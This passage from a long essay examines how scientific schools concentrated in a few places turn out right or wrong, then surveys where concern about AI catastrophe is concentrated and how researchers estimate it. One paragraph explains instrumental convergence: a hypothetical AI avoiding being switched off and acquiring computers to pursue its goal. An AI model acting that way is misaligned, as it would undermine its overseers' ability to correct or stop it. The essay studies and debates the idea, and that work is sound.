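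Worldwide, the mix usually changed slowly, but it changed sharply around 1987, 2002 and 2020. Vorobeva and colleagues attribute these jumps to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the COVID-19 pandemic. The explanation for 2020 is convincing, because research on infectious diseases and on modeling grew. The explanation for 2002 is less certain because, although engineering and computing grew, many papers published that year must have reported work begun before the attacks.

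The mix of topics in the United States was stable apart from the change around 2001. In China it changed about every five years in the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests that researchers were following the government's five-year plans. This is good evidence that politics affects what scientists study, but it does not show whether Chinese and American chemists would accept the same experiment as proof.

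*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how scientists work, using tens of millions of articles published since 1990. The researchers first identified topics that were converging and growing quickly, then looked at where the scientists closest to those topics worked. Chinese scientists appeared in nearly three times as many of these emerging areas as American scientists did. The researchers also looked for papers that combined ideas in ways that were surprising at the time but later became routine. China now produces the most papers with surprising combinations of keywords, but the United States and Europe have higher rates per paper. Their lead is larger for papers that cite unusual combinations of journals, a sign of work that crosses disciplines.

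Lockhart and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect differences in "research culture". Funding and prestige could also explain the gaps, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A surprising paper from a famous American university may start a trend because people notice it, while an equally good one from elsewhere goes unread. However, Lockhart and colleagues point out that prestige would not explain India's good results. Their main analysis also excludes papers that are not in English, which could hide original work published in Chinese or Japanese.

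Between 2010 and 2020, China went from last to first in its rate of work in emerging areas. A deep-rooted national style of reasoning would be unlikely to change that fast, but budgets and hiring can. The data therefore fit a difference in how countries organize research better than a difference in their standards of proof.

A more direct test would be to give the same anonymized manuscripts to reviewers trained in different countries and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If reviewers from one country consistently accepted arguments that others rejected, and differences in specialty did not explain it, that would be good evidence of a national standard of proof. Teplitskiy and colleagues' study of neuroscience reviews came close, but it did not compare reviewers by country.

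## Which features separated early insight from insularity

Countries rarely have their own standards of proof, so nationality does little to predict which concentrated schools will turn out to be right. Other features might be better predictors. The outcomes of eight cases are listed below, with early climate science added for comparison because it barely counted as a school. The years run roughly from a claim's first prominent statement until the answer was clear.

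| Case | Where believers worked | Why there | Outcome of the main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | South Africa, India, Switzerland, the Netherlands | Local rocks | Continents have moved: vindicated (55 years). Wegener's forces: refuted (under 20) |
| Deep learning | Toronto, Montreal, New York, a few other laboratories | Steady funding, a few committed teachers | Large layered networks can learn what people had designed by hand: vindicated (about 27). Deep networks need pretraining: refuted (6) |
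| N-rays | Nancy and Paris | Shared methods, local pride | The rays exist: refuted (3) |
| Italian algebraic geometry | Rome and other Italian universities | Shared teachers | Most theorems: absorbed (about 55 for the completeness theorem). Some of Severi's claims: refuted (34 to 50) |
| Behaviorism, ethology and Gestalt psychology | United States; Austria and the Netherlands; Germany | Different teachers, animals and tasks | Animals learn all connections equally easily: refuted (about 50). Behaviorist learning theory and Gestalt findings on perception: absorbed. Value of dividing innate from learned behavior: unresolved |
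| Cambridge capital controversy | Cambridge, England | One department | Capital has no general measure independent of profit: vindicated (13). Ownership explains profits better than scarcity: unresolved (about 70 so far) |
| Freshwater macroeconomics | Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester | Departments hired one another's students | Methods: absorbed (about 30). Expected monetary policy cannot change output: refuted (about 10) |
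| Copenhagen interpretation | Copenhagen and Göttingen | Bohr's institute and Born's group | Quantum mechanics is complete: unresolved (a century so far). Nobody could add hidden variables: refuted (20) |
| Early climate science (comparison) | Scattered, then laboratories in the United States and Sweden | Instruments, computers, military money | Carbon dioxide from fuel warms the Earth: vindicated (about 40) |

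Most of these schools were right about one thing and wrong or unproven on another, so a feature can at best suggest which claims to trust. It also has to be visible early, because nearly all of these claims were still open ten years after they appeared. A diagnostic feature is a property that people can observe before the outcome and that may indicate whether a school is right. Independent replication held up best of the seven plausible candidates.

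### Replication by outsiders

Contemporaries could check whether people outside a school had reproduced its results. Du Toit, who had not trained with Wegener, confirmed Wegener's geological matches in South America in 1923, more than 40 years before most geologists accepted drift. N-rays had at least 40 confirmations, but Ramsey and Haseman noticed at the time that nearly all came from France. Enriques's and Severi's proofs of the completeness theorem both failed, but Poincaré, who was outside their school and used different methods, proved the main result correctly.

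Replication across laboratories does not always separate early insight from insularity. In the case of behaviorism, many laboratories found the same gradual learning in rats, but they set the rats similar tasks, so their agreement could not show whether animals learn every association equally easily. Replication also cannot decide between the Copenhagen interpretation and Bohm's theory, because both predict the same results.

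Larger samples support the emphasis on independence. Danchev and colleagues examined 2,493 claims about how drugs affect genes, each supported by more than one paper. A claim passed if the drug changed the gene's activity in the reported direction in automated experiments, so guessing would succeed about half the time. For the most centralized claims, where a few authors wrote most of the papers, the odds of passing were 0.36 times those for the least centralized. For example, if 75% of the least centralized claims passed, only about 52% of the most centralized would.

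Independence between teams had a large effect in the other direction. The odds of passing were 6.3 times as high for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors as for those whose papers shared the most. Papers with an author in common agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, against 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Causation may partly run in reverse, since a real effect is easier for a new team to find and publish.

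Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, found a similar pattern in claims about how genes affect one another. But two of the three had worked on the earlier study, and both studies used data from the same program of experiments, so their finding is not the kind of independent confirmation they recommend.

Better support comes from finance. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to reanalyze 324 papers that drew on 13 events, such as changes in trading rules. The agents tried 62,409 defensible combinations of data and method. On average, only 25% of the combinations tried for a paper gave a statistically significant result in the direction the paper had reported. Claims held up less well when their authors had written more papers on the same events. But claims about events with more papers were not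 weaker on average, which suggests that the problem comes from the same people returning to a subject, not from the subject's popularity. However, the agents had to rebuild most of the data, and a true claim can fail under a noisy method.

### Countries that reported no failures

Counting confirmations is especially misleading where hardly anyone publishes failures. In *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (1998), Vickers, Harland and colleagues collected summaries of medical trials published between 1966 and 1995. Reviewers judged each result separately from its country of origin. Among the 252 acupuncture trials, all those from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan were favorable, as were 10 of the 11 from Russia or the Soviet Union.

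Vickers and colleagues also compared 405 trials of other treatments, because Chinese doctors might be better at acupuncture. The new treatment came out ahead in 75% of the English trials, 89% of the Japanese, 95% of the Taiwanese, 97% of the Russian or Soviet and 99% of the Chinese. Skill at acupuncture cannot explain these differences. Vickers and colleagues suggest publication bias, in which researchers or journals hold back disappointing results. The countries may also have tested different treatments, but it is hard to believe that 99% of any country's new treatments work.

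A positive trial is weak evidence if it comes from a place where nearly all trials are positive. Suppose half of all tested treatments work, and every trial of a working treatment is positive. If 75% of all trials are positive, half the trials of useless treatments must be positive, which gives a positive trial a likelihood ratio of 2. If 99% of all trials are positive, 98% of the trials of useless treatments must be positive, and the ratio falls to 1.02. A hundred positive trials from a place with the 99% rate could therefore be weaker evidence than a handful from a place with the 75% rate.

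Ernst (2014), in *and this is why we might as well forget about chinese acupuncture*, wrote that Chinese acupuncture trials still hardly ever had a negative result. An outsider can notice a record like this without knowing anything about acupuncture.

### Predictions and answers to critics

Dated predictions that rivals denied rank second. They are visible by definition, and they worked well for climate science, where researchers forecast warming when the recent trend was toward cooling. Their main drawback is that early ones are rare. Supporters of deep learning seem to have made none before 2012, yet they were right. A successful prediction also supports only the claim it follows from. Friedman correctly predicted that inflation and unemployment would rise together, but the later claim in freshwater economics that expected monetary policy has no effect on output still failed.

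Some predictions also deserve more credit than others. The psychologists Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions in the Philosophy*, suggest a score that can be written as

score = 1 − (error ÷ range of plausible outcomes)

Suppose a scientist predicts 0.6 °C of warming, the actual figure is 0.5 °C, and experts had considered anything from 0.5 °C of cooling to 1 °C of warming plausible. The error is 0.1 °C and the range is 1.5 °C, so the score is 1 − 0.1/1.5, or about 0.93. If experts had expected between 0.4 and 0.7 °C of warming, the same error would score only 0.67. A close prediction therefore scores higher when the plausible range is wide, but someone still has to judge what was plausible and whether rivals would have predicted the same thing.

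Published answers to the strongest critics rank third. They are easy to find, but almost any school can produce them. Blondlot answered doubts about N-rays with photographs and advice on how to look. LeCun, who was right, could not prove that training a neural network would find good weights. The two schools differed in their willingness to risk failure in public. Hinton's group entered a contest that tested its program on new pictures. Blondlot refused to say which sealed boxes gave off N-rays, and a refusal like that is a stronger warning than a weak answer to critics.

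### Local evidence and expert converts

The fourth feature is local access to evidence that others lack. It explains much of the early support for continental drift, and contemporaries knew which geologists had seen the southern rocks. Blondlot's circle also claimed a local advantage in seeing N-rays, in trained or "Latin" eyes, but was wrong. Special access is a good sign only if visitors can share it. Americans who went to Antarctica could see the evidence for drift themselves, but Wood saw no N-rays when he visited Nancy. Special access also isn't necessary, since the deep learning groups had no private evidence and succeeded with images and chips that anyone could use.

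The fifth feature is expert converts who join from outside while a view is still unpopular. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts* (2001), describes the usual order in which specialists accepted continental drift in the 1960s. Those who studied magnetism in rocks came first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, specialists in rock layers and finally geologists who worked on the continents. This is roughly the order one would expect if specialists changed their minds when evidence reached their own field. Solomon adds that they also gave extra weight to data they had produced themselves, and that some responded to pressure from colleagues.

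But experts can convert for bad reasons. Jean Becquerel knew a great deal about radiation and still worked on N-rays in support of Blondlot. De Broglie joined the Copenhagen side after failing to answer an objection that Bohm later answered. A conversion may be more informative when people give up a view they have a stake in. The Brelands made their living from conditioning when they reported its failures, and Schefold expected reswitching to be common before his own data showed it was rare.

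### Authority and the spread of a view

Agreement that depends on hiring, funding or authority ranks only sixth as a warning sign. This dependence makes the agreement weaker evidence for a view but does little to show that the view is false. Deep learning needed patient funders and climate science needed military money, and both were right. Power over dissenters is more worrying than funding that sustains a minority. Severi's standing made his errors harder to correct, and the association that opposed plate tectonics in Japan influenced who got posts and grants.

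Outsiders rarely see the decisions behind a grant or a job title. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that agreement between reviewers of the same neuroscience manuscript was only 0.19, even on validity alone, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). An editor's choice of reviewers can therefore easily decide whether a paper is accepted. Prestige is also an unreliable guide to which claims will hold up. Danchev and colleagues found that claims in prominent journals held up somewhat better, but Belikov and colleagues found that neither publication in a top journal nor the involvement of a top scientist predicted whether a claim would hold up.

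Falling geographic concentration as evidence grows is the least useful of the seven features. Belief in continental drift and in deep learning did spread quickly once the evidence was strong, but by then outsiders hardly needed this feature to judge them. Two cases also don't fit the pattern. The Copenhagen interpretation spread around the world through students and textbooks without evidence that favored it over Bohm's theory. The English critics of aggregate capital won their technical point, but their school shrank.

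Ideas also spread for reasons unrelated to evidence. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (Gates, Mane and Gao, 2024) used 57.6 million papers to find which countries cite each other more or less than chance would predict. These patterns were related to the quality of a country's papers, but also to shared language, continent and form of government. The study also followed 7,327 ideas that each began in one country. The odds that an idea reached another country were about 1.5 times as high if that country tended to favor the originating country's papers, and about 0.8 times as high if it tended to neglect them. A true idea from a neglected country could therefore stay concentrated there for a long time.

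### Solomon's test for a whole dispute

Solomon proposes judging the dispute instead of the school. She calls anything that pushes a scientist toward a theory a "decision vector". Some of these influences are empirical, such as a preference for theories that have made successful predictions, while pride, peer pressure and deference to a teacher are non-empirical. Solomon thinks scientists cannot get rid of the non-empirical ones and often do not need to, as long as the influences do not all favor the same theory.

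Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, set out Miriam Solomon's conditions for dissent and consensus, from her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*. While rival theories each explain things the others cannot, empirical influences should favor each theory in proportion to its successes. If one theory explains six findings and its rival explains four others, those influences should favor them in a ratio of about 6 to 4. Non-empirical influences, such as pride, money and loyalty, should equally favor all theories that have some success. Scientists should all settle on one theory only when it has every success available in the field.

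By this standard, the argument over drift went fairly well. Holmes had worked in the Southern Hemisphere, which inclined him toward drift, and young British geologists picked up that inclination from his 1944 textbook. Others had biases against drift, so both sides kept working. Genetics did worse, in Solomon's view. Most influences favored the idea that genes in the cell's nucleus control everything else, and Barbara McClintock's work on how genes affect one another took many years to be accepted. In quantum mechanics, almost every influence favored the Copenhagen interpretation, but Solomon thinks physicists were lucky, because Bohm's theory had no successes of its own that they could have overlooked.

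Her test assesses whether a field is likely to find out which side is right, but does not identify that side. That likelihood matters when a minority needs support before anyone can judge its view.

Rolin and Wray object that nobody could apply the test in time. Scientists seldom report their pride or their loyalties, and may not be aware of them, so a funder cannot make sure these influences balance. A funder who wants to protect a promising minority can instead look at what its theory has explained. They also think Solomon asks too little of individuals, who should have to defend or revise a view when someone challenges it. Otherwise effort may be spread among rival groups that never learn from each other. The practical objection is strong, since historians still disagree about why Weimar physicists gave up causality, even with the letters available to them.

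In *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, Oreskes objects to the rule about consensus. She argues that perhaps no theory has ever met it, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as the ideal. She also points out that people have used dissent politically, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. A field that protected every dissenting view equally would be easy to exploit.

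### Why eight cases cannot give a formula

These cases are well known because they ended dramatically or caused a famous quarrel. A group that was quietly wrong for ten years and then broke up would probably not be among them. The cases therefore cannot show what share of concentrated schools are right, or how many forgotten failures also had expert converts and good answers to their critics.

Examples are easy to find for almost any rule. Faust and Meehl point out that if history contains tens of thousands of scientific episodes, an approach that works only 1% of the time will still have hundreds of successes. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, uses this point to criticize a well-known argument by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan listed 13 theories that had worked well although they described things that do not exist, such as the ether. He used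 them to deny that a theory's success comes from describing the world correctly. McAllister replies that success and accuracy could still go together in most theories, and that the 13 may be exceptions, perhaps chosen for that reason. He thinks case studies are good for suggesting hypotheses but bad for testing general ones.

His example of a proper test concerns the belief that younger scientists accept new ideas faster. David Hull and two colleagues studied 67 British scientists who were born before 1839 and lived until at least 1869, and recorded when each accepted evolution after Darwin's book appeared in 1859. Those who had accepted it by 1869 were 39.6 years old on average in 1859, compared with 48.1 for those who had not. But age explained less than 10% of the variation, and among those who accepted evolution, the older scientists were as quick as the younger ones, which a historian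 who picked only a few stubborn old men would have missed.

An unbiased study of concentrated schools would also have to choose its cases without regard to how they turned out. For example, researchers could list the disputed claims in several fields' journals for 1960 and draw a few hundred at random, including forgotten ones. They would use authors' addresses to identify which claims were geographically concentrated, and the others would serve as a comparison. One group of raters would score the seven features using only documents from the time, without knowing the outcome. A second group would judge how each claim had fared after a fixed number of years, including those still unresolved.

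Faust and Meehl recommend studying small theories, because a single subject such as digestion may have hundreds of them. Their outcomes would also be easier to hide than that of a theory like continental drift, which every geologist knows. Faust and Meehl would use statistics to set the weight of each feature, then check the result on new cases and in other fields. They caution against relying on overall impressions, citing a 1972 study in which doctors examined tissue samples from patients with a fatal disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of some of the details they had recorded predicted survival with modest accuracy.

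With eight cases, luck alone could produce a convincing rule. If each school had proved either right or wrong, a feature assigned by coin toss would match at least seven of the eight outcomes about 3.5% of the time. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would match that well is about 22%. Combinations of features are even harder to test, because seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways and eight cases can cover at most eight of them.

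These cases are too few to produce a formula, and they were hand-picked. The order of the seven features is a hypothesis that a larger study might overturn. The preference for independent evidence has the most support from outside these cases, but that support is limited to narrow claims about genes, drugs and financial markets.

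## Where concern about AI catastrophe is concentrated

Some people think advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. A few small groups in California and England developed most of the arguments for this view, and many of the people who work on the problem full time are still based near them. People who agree that the risk is serious are much more widely spread, and they include many AI researchers who know little about the arguments.

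### Where the arguments came from

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on, until people were far behind. For decades few researchers pursued the idea.

Two small organizations later made AI catastrophe a research subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Atlanta in 2000, and it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom started Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

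One of their central arguments is instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove theorems. It can't prove any if someone switches it off, and it can prove more with more computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers, although nobody gave it either goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, so a very capable AI might compete with people for control without being hostile to them. Critics reply that AI systems may remain tools with no drives of their own.

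A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) recalls that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015. Much of the money for the field's later growth came from the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's largest donor, mainly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

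### Staff, jobs and papers

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety by September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The ten largest technical groups on McAleese's list had 287 staff, nearly half the technical total. Six of the ten have their headquarters in the Bay Area and three in London, though some of their staff work elsewhere. Policy work is more dispersed, and its largest employer on the list is the European AI Office in Brussels, with about 50 people.

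These figures are rough, because McAleese estimated them from websites and published research. A researcher at a Berkeley center told him the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10. A researcher at a Cambridge center thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant topics. The list also probably misses many Chinese groups. It includes five that are clearly Chinese, with 45 people in total, about 4% of everyone listed.

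Job advertisements show a similar pattern. In a reply to the forum question *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, one person counted 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. San Francisco had 61 and London had 16. Some of this clustering follows the AI industry, but safety jobs seem more concentrated than AI jobs in general. The Bay Area had nearly a quarter of American generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023, according to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs*.

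Some people in the field also worry about this. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that concentrating too many people in one place can lead to groupthink, but notes that the British and Bay Area groups already have different priorities.

Research papers are spread much more widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University trained a program to identify papers on AI safety, and the observatory's *AI safety* gives the results for 2019 to 2024. At least 21% of the papers had an American author and 12% a Chinese one, and the number with a Chinese author was growing much faster. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and Tsinghua University in Beijing published the most, and Berkeley came sixth.

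American researchers are still overrepresented in the most-cited work on AI safety. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, 44% of the most-cited safety papers had American authors and 18% had Chinese ones. For AI research as a whole, ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives 36% and 31%. But ETO left out papers published only in Chinese, and it defined safety very broadly. Many of the papers it counted are about security or reliability, which people can work on without worrying about extinction.

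The same caution applies to surveys of "AI risk experts". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them. Of the 211 who gave a region, 43% were in North America, 36% in Europe and 8% in Asia. Only 46% of the 272 listed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals as an area of expertise.

### How likely AI researchers think catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers. Grace works at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the team emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It offered them $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to reply than others. Of those it reached, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

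In one question, researchers were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in AI Impacts' first survey in 2016, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. About 42% of researchers gave it less than 5%, while 38% gave it at least 10% and a tenth gave it at least 25%.

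Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving different people different versions of the question, three in all. The table compares the answers with those of two groups that had a special interest in the subject. One is 59 people who attended a February 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields and agreed to publish their answers. The other is an audience at a Harvard talk by MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed this audience before he spoke and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

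| Who answered | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | From human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | From future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Leaders in the field, February 2026 | Before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
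| Harvard audience, March 2026 | If AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | about 50% | about 50% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording clearly affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The survey is therefore better evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

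Region made little difference to the researchers' answers. On the direct questions, those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe. On the question about five outcomes, the median for extinction-level harm was 5% for all regions. Medians were also the same for university and company researchers. Where people studied is an imperfect guide to where they work now, since many researchers from Asia move to the United States.

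Whether the concern belongs to a concentrated school therefore depends on what counts as a "substantial" chance. If 5% is enough, 58% of the AI researchers surveyed share the concern, which makes it a majority view. If the threshold is 25%, only about a tenth of them share it, but half or more of the leaders at the February meeting did. So the definition fits people with high estimates much better than it fits everyone who is worried.

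The results are also getting old. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round should be out soon. Another weakness is that people in the AI safety community run most of these surveys. McAleese lists AI Impacts itself as a safety organization. Grace's team published its analysis plan in advance and found no sign that a skewed set of respondents had greatly affected the results, but a survey by people with no stake in the answer would be more convincing.

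### Whether skeptics know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether people doubt AI's existential risk because they haven't encountered the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Of his 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that he had also attended.

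Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Safety researchers disagreed most strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

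About 63% of respondents had never heard of the AI safety concept "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

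Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his own experiment offers little support for this. Some participants read a short warning about advanced AI and others read an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage is a weak test, but the correlation between familiarity and concern could also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

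The Harvard talk changed more minds. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to agree. Before the talk, the audience's estimates were not significantly related to how much they already knew, which counts against a simple link between knowledge and worry, at least among people who choose to attend such an event.

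### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Members of the same scientific school can disagree about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all took part in the CIFAR program on neural networks and shared a Turing Award, but Hinton and Bengio have become two of the best-known people to warn about AI, while LeCun dismisses the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in 2023 Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put it below 1%.

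Location doesn't explain the split either. Hinton lives in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, both far from the Bay Area and London, and LeCun has long worked in New York. Employers are a more plausible influence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, while LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, so selling AI doesn't always lead people to play down the danger.

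The disagreement is partly about the technology. LeCun has argued that language models lack a basic understanding of the physical world, and that engineers will be able to design safe goals into the systems that replace them. Hinton doubts that people can stay in control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. Three famous people are enough to show that a shared background does not determine opinion on this question, but not enough to show how much it usually influences opinion.

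### Where skepticism is common

Concern is concentrated at the leading AI companies, and skepticism may be concentrated at universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Every interviewee at a leading AI company said colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. The academics were more skeptical, and many had hardly considered the idea.

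Both sides gave reasons to distrust the other's environment. One doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor called skepticism part of academic culture. Company researchers said people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and skeptics added that firms have a motive to exaggerate what their products will do. All of these could sustain agreement without evidence, in universities and companies at the same time. But company researchers also said they had watched earlier predictions of failure prove wrong, which would be a better reason for their views.

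This seems to conflict with the 2023 survey, in which university and company researchers gave the same medians. But that survey covered all kinds of companies and asked about extinction, while the interviews concentrated on five leading developers and asked about self-improving AI. There were also few interviews, and ten participants were recruited through recommendations or professional contacts.

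Field and colleagues also heard that the idea of an intelligence explosion is not taken very seriously in China. A Chinese professor told them that companies there care about applications and making money. Participants described similar skepticism in Germany and Britain, although London is one of the main centers of AI safety work. These impressions come from a few people, and the higher estimates from researchers who studied in Asia are a reason not to rely on them.

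### Statements and public opinion

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and 23 others published an article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. Their co-authors included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, another Turing Award winner. Field and colleagues quote a statement from an international meeting of scientists in Beijing that no AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

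These documents show that some eminent scientists in China and the West share the concern, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. The surveys of researchers are better evidence of that, despite their low response rates.

Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Few voters can have examined the technical arguments, so their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real. It does show that worry had spread well beyond the groups that developed the arguments, and the lower figure at Harvard suggests that it is not confined to elite universities.

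Ordinary residents of the Bay Area don't seem to share the concerns of its AI safety groups to any unusual degree. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports that residents there were more worried than other Californians about bias, harmful content and factual errors, but less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. It does not report a difference in fear of extinction.

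## Whether AI risk concern resembles the vindicated or the refuted schools

Concern about AI catastrophe combines four claims: that AI will soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work, that trained systems will sometimes pursue aims their makers did not intend, that developers will find this hard to detect and correct, and that the result could be human extinction or a comparable disaster. As with Wegener's theory, some of these claims could be right and others wrong. Someone could accept the first three but not the fourth, for example because they expect people to notice failures while these are still small.

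### Forecasts of what AI could do

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build a machine far more intelligent than themselves before the end of the 20th century, but they did not. Some recent enthusiasts have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, and four of the five that had come due by September were wrong. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the list is short and limited to the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it does not show how often such forecasts fail.

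Studies that put the same questions to many people have mostly found the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

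| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favor of the specialists' forecast. If the four results were independent, multiplying them would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so the true figure is probably much closer to the 2 to 4 that each result gives alone. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024.

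The specialists were also more worried. Longterm Wiki gives their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so that finding supports neither side. It is a weak test of whether the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them about extinction, because many of the short-term questions had nothing to do with AI.

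Mathematics has since produced larger surprises. In August and September 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems worth $1 million each, of which mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2027. Some experts gave low figures partly because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast on isinlor's (2020) page was 2031 for the next solution by anyone and 2035 for one by an AI working alone.

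In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Two months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of code long. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

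Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The main error was in cybersecurity, where forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%.

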